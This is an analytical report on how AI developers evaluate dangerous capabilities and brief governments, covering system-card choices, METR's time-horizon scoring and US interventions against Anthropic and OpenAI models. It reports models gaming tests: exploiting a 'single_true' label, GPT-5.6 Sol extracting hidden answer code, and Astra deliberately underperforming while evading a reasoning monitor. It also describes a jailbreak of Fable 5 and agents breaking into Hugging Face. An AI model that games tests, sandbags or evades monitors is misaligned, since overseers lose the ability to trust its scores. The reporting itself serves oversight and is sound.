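No company can test a bioweapons threshold directly, so developers use safer tasks that need some of the same skills and set a pass mark for each. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and added three. In one of the new tests, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying receptor proteins from different mammals. Astra missed the pass mark on all four current tests. It scored 0.528 on the test OpenAI kept, which concerns the packaging of viral shells and has a pass mark of 0.600.

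OpenAI describes the pass marks for the new tests as preliminary and difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a statistical baseline. It doesn't say whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores.

OpenAI had good reasons to drop the old tests. In one, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bound to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one did from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". The other test scored answers against a computer model's predictions, which no laboratory results had confirmed. OpenAI published Astra's scores on both tests one last time, and they were lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the change of tests doesn't seem to have hidden a rise in ability.

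Developers can also skip tests. Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological tests on Opus 4.8, with no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model) and no uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work. Anthropic's reason was that Opus 4.8 did not surpass Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. The automated scores mostly support this, with some exceptions. For example, on one criterion in a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, Opus 4.8 scored 0.457 and Mythos Preview scored 0.088. Skipping the human trials is sensible as long as the automated tests would detect any improvement those trials would have found.

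### Drawing out the capability

A model's score depends on the time, tools and attempts that testers give it. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. In the browser test, OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies working on parts of the task. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts later found that the version of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

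Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 much less time for a task in designing RNA sequences. The model had eight attempts, with two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text that models process). Anthropic also tried a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and access to reports from earlier attempts. Both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better in this version, though not on every measure. Human participants also had two hours, so the shorter version allows a fair comparison with people, but it is weaker evidence of what a patient attacker could get from the model.

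Weak elicitation is hard to detect from a score alone. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's capabilities as a result.

The model might also deliberately underperform on tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it underperforms unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. A low score on a test like this is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score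 is that it's dangerous.

### Scoring the attempts

Testers have to decide how to score a model's refusals. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, well below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. With refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as successes, it scored 90%. Leaving those questions out, as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests, would give about 86%. A company could make its model look safer by reporting only the 63.33%, which is accurate. OpenAI reports both 63.33% and 90%, and relies on the higher figure because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

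Shortcuts raise a similar problem. OpenAI used a test called ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and tries to turn it into an attack. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and attacked through a different one it recalled. OpenAI cites this as a sign that exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated Astra's perfect score. In ExploitGym, another test in the same card, a judge checks that the model used the intended flaw, so the same attack would have counted as a failure.

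### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can have a very large effect, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing this with how long the model runs.

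To get the figure, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate drops to 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

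Suppose a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, with four honest successes, four cheats and two honest failures. If cheats count as failures, it succeeds 40% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than a day. If they count as successes, its rate is 80% and its horizon is longer than a day. Leaving them out gives four successes in six attempts, or 67%, so the horizon is still longer than a day, but the estimate rests on less data.

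METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol followed this pattern:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the reliable range |

When cheats counted as successes, the success rate stayed above half even on the longest tasks, so METR could only estimate a horizon by extending the curve far beyond those tasks. Excluding the cheats removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

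An official who heard only "11.3 hours" would probably think the model was no more capable than older ones, since Transformer puts that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. One who heard "270 hours" might think the model could do nearly seven weeks of skilled work on its own. The 71-hour figure may be the most misleading because it sounds like a careful compromise, but its interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

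METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. If an official needs a single number, 11.3 hours is the best choice, because METR had adopted the rule behind it as its standard. But this rule counts breaking into the test as failing it, and an official worried about hacking would want to know about the break-in.

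### Choosing the version

Developers save many versions of a model during training, and they don't run every test on the one they sell. Anthropic ran its red-teaming, uplift trials and automated CB-1 tests on an earlier, "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final model. An earlier version may be less capable than the final one. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly.

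Results about safeguards also depend on which version was tested. If Anthropic told officials that "the model" blocks a certain request, that might be true of Fable 5, which has extra filters, but not of Mythos 5. Similarly, the hacking results that OpenAI published on 1 September were for the version of Astra available through Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, not the default version.

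### Selecting the results

The September post and the system card that followed two days later show how much the choice of evidence can matter. In the post, OpenAI reported the attacks on the browser and the operating system, the perfect ExploitBench score and its concern that Astra might have seen those flaws in training. The card added that the first successful browser attack was against a version with missing protections. It also reported that in Irregular's tests Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Both documents support the claim that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, but someone who had read only the post would have less reason to doubt that Astra was Critical.

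Even a system card leaves out some details. OpenAI describes its published account of Astra's safeguards as a summary of an internal report, which contains details that might help attackers. This risk is a good reason to withhold those details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from officials with security clearance, who could ask for the full report.

### Signs of understatement and exaggeration

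A developer may want to play down a danger so that it can release a model, or play up an ability to impress customers and officials. Both can leave traces in a system card:

| Choice | Possible sign of playing down | Possible sign of playing up |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | New wording shortly before a close decision, without the old wording beside it | A dramatic label that rests on undefined words and a few successes |
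| Tests | Hard tests or human trials disappear, with no final scores | The main result comes from a public test whose answers the model may have seen |
| Elicitation | Short time limits and few attempts, with no sign of what more would achieve | Experts guide the model, but the card credits the model alone |
| Scoring | Refusals count as failures, and there is no adjusted figure | The best of many attempts appears as if it were typical |
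| Version | Only the version with safeguards, or a much earlier one | Results from a restricted version appear under the name of the public one |
| Results | "No evidence of danger" from a trial too small to find any | Striking examples with no failure rate or comparison with older models |

None of these signs proves bad faith, and most have innocent explanations. Small trials, for instance, are common because experts are scarce. Anthropic's chemical weapons trial for Mythos 5 compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. A trial that size would probably miss a moderate effect, whatever the company hoped to find. The signs are more worrying when several point the same way, which they don't in the Astra card. OpenAI counted refusals in a way that made the model look more dangerous in biology, but also disclosed that its perfect hacking score might be inflated.

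### What a good evidence pack contains

The evidence pack is the set of documents that a developer gives officials for a briefing. A good one would let them see how the conclusion would change if the developer had made other reasonable choices. It should contain:

- The exact wording of each threshold and its pass marks, with the date on which the developer fixed them. If it changed any after testing began, the pack should give the old wording and the reason.
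- Every run of every test, including failures and runs that testers stopped early. A full log can go in an annex, but the summary should say how many attempts lie behind each success.
- The name of the model version next to each result, the safeguards that were on, and any later training.
- The time, tools, tokens and human help that the model had, and whether its score was still rising when testing ended.
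- The scoring rule, and the result under any other rule that would change the conclusion.
- A range for each estimate. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This tells officials much more than the single figure.

If the pack includes work by outside testers, it should also identify who could edit or block their findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from sharing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

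Fixing thresholds in advance has a drawback, because testing may reveal that a test is broken, as it did with the "single_true" label. The developer should then be free to drop the test, provided that it still reports the score and explains the decision. It should also send officials any later corrections. OpenAI, for example, revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publishing the card because it had set the tests up incorrectly.

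## What the developer stands to gain or lose from the government's response

A developer that warns officials about a model gives them a reason to act. Their response can delay the release, costing the developer weeks of sales, or bring it a large customer. It can also affect any government contracts, pending lawsuits or planned share offering, as well as the developer's standing against rivals and its influence over future rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each had all of these at stake in 2026.

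### Release dates, share offerings and rules

Every week of delay gives customers time to settle on a rival's model. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people when a government order took it offline, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI therefore hopes to sell the ability most likely to make officials want a delay.

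Both companies have filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) argued that open hostility with the administration could hinder its offering. The risk that officials might switch off its models again could also hinder it. OpenAI was considering delaying its offering until 2027, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Investors in either company would want to know how easily the government could interrupt its sales.

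A company on good terms with officials can also help write the tests it will later have to pass. OpenAI has worked with the administration on what it calls "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards).

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

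Anthropic briefed the government on Mythos Preview during a fight with the Pentagon over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks broke down in late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label barred the armed forces from using Claude, and defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. No US business had received the label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

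Anthropic challenged the supply chain risk label in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to impose it. In California, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the military considered necessary. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

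On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

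While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, other officials were trying to get Mythos. In April, one of them told Axios that talks were making progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described some officials phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others worked to expand agencies' access to them. A defence official had told Axios at the height of the feud that the talks continued only because "these guys are that good".

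An impressive briefing could therefore win Anthropic allies in one part of the government while the company fought another in court. In October, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of what the government might lose by excluding the company, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. But warnings about AI can also help the Pentagon. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon.

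### OpenAI's contract, lawsuit and rivals

OpenAI gained from Anthropic's trouble. Within hours of the blacklisting, it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems in a deal reportedly worth $200 million, according to SFist (2026), which cites NPR. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* describes the deal as allowing all lawful uses, the term Anthropic had rejected, but Altman said the agreement bans domestic mass surveillance and requires human responsibility for the use of force. Both descriptions could be accurate if the contract relies on limits already in law and policy, as his wording suggests. He admitted that the "optics don't look good", according to Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

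OpenAI had a military contract to protect when it briefed officials on its later models. The US government was also among the first testers of Astra's full hacking ability, which OpenAI hopes to sell more widely. Officials who review OpenAI's models may work for a government that uses and pays for them, so both sides have a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

OpenAI's big lawsuit in this period came from a competitor, xAI owner Elon Musk, who claims that OpenAI should not have used his charitable donation to build a for-profit business. A federal jury heard the case in the spring. Platformer reported in May that Musk was seeking up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman. A briefing on a new model matters much less to this case than to Anthropic's, in which the government is the opponent. A record of dealing carefully with officials might improve OpenAI's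 reputation, but there is no sign that the lawsuit influenced its briefings.

The two companies' political standing was visible at the G7 summit in June, when Fable 5 was offline. Altman sat beside Trump, while Amodei sat across the room beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron. In September Altman appeared with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, before G20 ministers. OpenAI still faced government requests, but its better relations may have made them easier to negotiate.

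### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. It said it had spent the preceding weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private groups, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic warned at launch that someone probably would eventually.

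Officials had already begun to lose trust in Anthropic over access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan. Other accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

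Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, provided the immediate trigger. Its researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

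Late the next afternoon, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

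Anthropic and the administration disagree about much of what led up to the letter. Anthropic's version comes partly from unnamed people close to the company. The administration's comes partly from unnamed officials and partly from a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser, that the Miami Herald quoted. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) includes claims from both sides.

| Disputed point | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
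|---|---|---|
| The launch of Fable 5 | It notified the government several times and received explicit approval | It knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway |
| The telecom firm | It cut off access promptly when asked, without any threat | Officials threatened export controls after learning of the firm's access |
| The warning on 12 June | Officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat | Officials had spent hours asking it to withdraw the model |
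| Its response | It disputed the finding but did not refuse to resolve the problem | Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused" |
| The jailbreak | It revealed minor flaws that other models can also find | It gave access to dangerous hacking abilities |

Neither side has released records that would settle these points. The claim of explicit approval deserves some caution, because another source close to the company told Axios only that the government had not objected. An official's silence on hearing a launch date is much weaker than approval, but it suggests that officials knew the model was coming and did not then see an urgent need to stop the launch.

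Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour Executive Order 14409. The order was ten days old, its framework was not due until August, and participation was voluntary, so it's unclear what Anthropic had failed to do. The officials may have meant that the company had ignored the order's spirit by dismissing a security concern.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted partners among US companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost 19 days after it went offline. The broader group of Glasswing partners had to wait longer.

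In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its technical staff available to help. It also promised to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government testing and research.

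Anthropic also changed its negotiators. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Some of the promises build on testing Anthropic already did with the government, so it's hard to tell how much the company gave up to get its models back. It did accept a less useful product to block a technique it still considered harmless.

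### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The company previewed its release plans and the models' capabilities for the government. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked it to start the release with a small group of partners. Altman also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

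The source said that the government had intervened because the model was "Mythos-like". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete, working attack on its own, and placed the model below the company's Critical threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since a model can resemble Mythos without being Critical by OpenAI's definition. But they show that a company's own thresholds do not decide when officials will act.

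On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article in an AI newsletter. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios and the newsletter called the partners government-approved. Altman's complaint on X fits the second account better. He wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

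CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In the meantime, OpenAI had held back a broad launch and let officials see who its first customers were. It complained publicly that the arrangement kept its best tools from people who needed them, and said this should not become the long-term default. But it also said complying with the request was the strongest path to a wider release soon.

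Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the company had permission to release the model. A White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and release decisions rested entirely with the companies. Although the official may be right about the law, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than advice, because the government had just forced its main rival to withdraw two models.

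### The voluntary review of Astra

OpenAI publicly warned about Astra in August, the day after concluding that the model might be Critical, and promised to work with government agencies on testing. In September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He told Axios in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and called it productive. Neither side has published what officials saw, how long they had the model, or whether they asked for changes.

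There is also no public evidence that the review delayed the launch. OpenAI gave two other reasons for a delay of "a certain number of weeks": it paused work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then took extra time to strengthen Astra's safeguards. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the attack.

The company also limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. It accepted that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI presented these restrictions as requirements of its own safety policy. Officials may have pressed for some of them in private, but it would be wrong to count them as concessions to the government without evidence.

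### Whether the interventions were arbitrary

Officials had a reasonable case for acting against Fable 5. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards, so a report that outsiders had got around the safeguards deserved a fast response. Bessent was worried about attacks on the financial system. One official told Axios that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences before a model at or above the level of Mythos came out. Support for the order was bipartisan. Democratic senator Mark Kelly agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to the law firm Steptoe.

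Critics objected to the evidence and to the legal tool. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the response was "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stretched export rules written for other purposes and stood on "very shaky legal ground". Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether its motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

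Much of the disagreement is about what a small jailbreak proves. Officials could argue that if one simple trick gets past the safeguards, a more skilled attacker may find one that unlocks everything. Anthropic said the technique reached only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a safety margin. Every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the single exploit in the report. Anthropic added that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

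If those results are right, the report was weak evidence for such a drastic order. But the results, including the account of CAISI's view, come from Anthropic. The government may also have had information it did not share. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

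The strongest evidence of arbitrariness is that officials described the rules differently from one month to the next. In June, one told Axios that any Mythos-level model would need to go through the administration. In July, the White House denied that companies needed permission. A developer planning a launch could not have followed both statements. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the same newsletter as the GPT-5.6 article, is more sceptical of intervention but also calls for a predictable process. It discloses that one of the people behind the newsletter sits on Amazon's board.

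### Alarm as marketing or lobbying

Some officials and rivals suspect that developers exaggerate danger for their own gain, for instance to sell the product. The administration official who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" in April implied as much. Altman reportedly called the restricted release of Mythos "fear-based marketing", but the quotation comes from an anonymous page, Clauday's *Sam Altman Eats His Words on Cyber Access*, and should be treated with caution. The same page notes that OpenAI soon announced a restricted release of its own, for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

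Critics also argue that alarm leads to rules that only large companies can afford. In February 2025 Vice President Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Sacks later accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned foreign ministers against frightening messages about AI, but his company sells the chips that AI runs on and would lose sales if fear slowed spending.

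Anthropic's conduct partly answers the first version. It held Mythos Preview back from most customers, and to catch misuse of Fable 5 it began keeping customer data for 30 days, a change it said carried "real costs" with those customers. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called it public-spirited of the company to withhold Mythos Preview and brief the government. A company interested only in publicity could have chosen something cheaper. Still, scarcity can attract customers, and foreign governments and businesses were soon pressing for access to Mythos.

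In reply to the second version, Anthropic says it wants strong rules applied equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules can still favour the companies that help write them. Anthropic's proposed scale rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two criteria, so the scale would probably have counted against a shutdown. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic and its partners that sell models have an obvious interest in them.

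Altman answers that OpenAI sits in the "pragmatic" centre. He has condemned both blind optimism and "doomerism" in pursuit of power or control. OpenAI said it disclosed its early concerns about Astra because the public and security experts deserved to know about a possible shift in capabilities. That is a good reason, but customers also learned from the announcement that a much stronger model was on its way.

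### How the response affects candour

Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order against Anthropic could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic's openness did not directly trigger the order. Amazon reported the finding, and officials were angry partly because Anthropic had played it down. Another developer might conclude that it should tell officials about a jailbreak before somebody else does.

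Whether the developer learns to report problems or stay silent depends on how likely an outsider is to find them. Suppose that reporting a flaw leads to a two-week delay half the time, so the developer loses one week on average. If it says nothing, there is a one-in-five chance that an outsider reports the flaw and officials impose a three-week shutdown. The developer then loses 0.6 weeks on average, so silence is the better choice. If the outsider's chance rises to one in two, the average loss from silence is 1.5 weeks and reporting becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, and they leave out honesty, the law and the harm that the flaw might do. But the example shows that officials can encourage candour by responding less harshly to companies that come forward and by making hidden problems easier for others to find.

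Officials' reactions also affect which facts a developer wants to share. Agencies wanted to use Mythos when they learned it could find hidden flaws, but Fable was shut down over news of a gap in its safeguards. Judging by these two cases alone, a developer would talk at length about what its model can do and say as little as possible about how its safeguards fail. But GPT-5.6 was delayed because of its ability alone, so a developer might prefer to present its model as useful but not quite as strong as Mythos.

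The Pentagon dispute adds another risk, because the appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The 17 former officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can get it a supply-chain label. A developer might respond by dropping a safeguard, or by keeping it and telling the military less about it. The second choice would leave officials worse informed about a system they depend on.

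So far, the leading companies have not visibly stopped disclosing concerns about their models. OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra less than two months after the Fable order, and Anthropic promised to tell officials more about jailbreaks than before. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a finding that a company withheld would leave no public trace. OpenAI also had some reason to expect a milder response than Anthropic had received.

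Officials could reduce the incentive to stay silent by saying in advance how they will respond to reports of flaws. For example, they could give a developer that promptly reports a jailbreak a fixed number of days to fix it before they consider restricting the model, unless attackers are already using the jailbreak. The drawback is that the model might remain on sale with a known weakness during that time. Anthropic's proposed severity scale could help officials decide which weaknesses can wait, as long as someone other than the developer scores them.

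## What the developer can say in public afterwards

OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 9 July, after the 13-day preview the government had requested. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Those words don't specify whether OpenAI had changed the model, its safeguards, its customer list or only its schedule. An agreement with the government may have prevented Altman from giving details, or he may have chosen not to give them. Readers need some idea of what the company was free to say in order to judge a statement like this.

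### Limits on what developers may say

Six things can keep a developer quiet after a briefing, but only two have visibly restricted what people said about a frontier model. The other four follow from general law, the text of Order 14409 or the companies' incentives.

| Limit | Who imposes it | What it covers | When it ends | Evidence in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The government | Officials' secret tests and findings; nuclear weapons data | Usually within 25 years; no set date for nuclear weapons data | Classified testing is documented; its effect on public statements is inferred |
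| Nondisclosure terms on government access | Agencies and the developer, by agreement | Unknown | Unknown | The order provides for them; their effect is inferred |
| Embargo on unpatched flaws | The developer, following industry custom | Details that would help an attacker | When a fix is out, or often after 90 days | Documented |
| Partner contracts | The developer and its partners | Findings, tools and sometimes the partner's involvement | When the contract ends or the developer relaxes it | Documented |
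| Securities rules | Congress and the securities regulator | Publicity that could promote the shares | A few weeks after trading starts | Inferred |
| Silence to keep officials friendly | The developer | Anything that might annoy officials | Whenever the developer chooses | Inferred |

Officials can classify their own testers' findings, and a company employee with a security clearance who reveals them can face prosecution. The company can normally still publish its own tests. It may also have nothing secret to reveal, because under Order 14409 agencies share their assessments with developers only as they see fit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for a response, and that a developer can do little to contest a finding that its model is covered, since the record is classified and the order defines no standard. Davis Wright Tremaine says the agencies' assessments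 may build on evaluations that CAISI has already done. A developer might therefore know some of the test results but not how officials reached their conclusion.

Stricter rules apply to nuclear weapons. Most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists. The government has long held that this includes data produced by private people, so a model that wrote out a workable design might create a secret that its developer could not publish. Anthropic has tested its models with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, and in 2025 it announced that they had built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The company could probably still say that testing took place and how accurate the filter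 was, but not which questions the testers asked or what a dangerous answer contained. This is an inference from the statute, as the terms of the testing don't appear to be public.

Much less is known about the nondisclosure terms that Order 14409 allows. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists them among the order's protections, which fits the view that they mainly protect the developer's secrets. Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra, and Anthropic has described CAISI's opinion of its safeguards, so no agreement seems to have stopped either company from admitting that officials were involved. In both cases, though, the public has only the company's account of what US officials did.

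The embargo on unpatched flaws is easier to observe. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws but gave technical details only for some that software makers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This does not prove that the flaw was real or serious.

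People who report a flaw customarily give the software's maker about 90 days before they publish it, and Tech Brew wrote in May that such deadlines were running. Under that custom, a flaw reported on 7 April would have become public by 6 July. Anthropic has promised to reveal details once a fix is in place, but has set no deadline. By 2 June its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which described checking, reporting and patching them as the new bottleneck. So outsiders may have to wait a long time to check the company's most striking claim, and officials have to make decisions about the model in the meantime.

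OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to sell shares, so securities law affects what they can say. US rules restrict publicity that could raise interest in an offering, and lawyers often advise executives to say nothing out of the ordinary until it's over. The rules allow factual information that a company regularly gives its customers, so an ordinary system card is probably safe. An interview about how far a new model is ahead of its rivals is riskier. But a prospectus must disclose material risks, and the government's ability to take a model off the market overnight is an obvious one. There is no public sign that either company has changed a statement about a briefing for these reasons.

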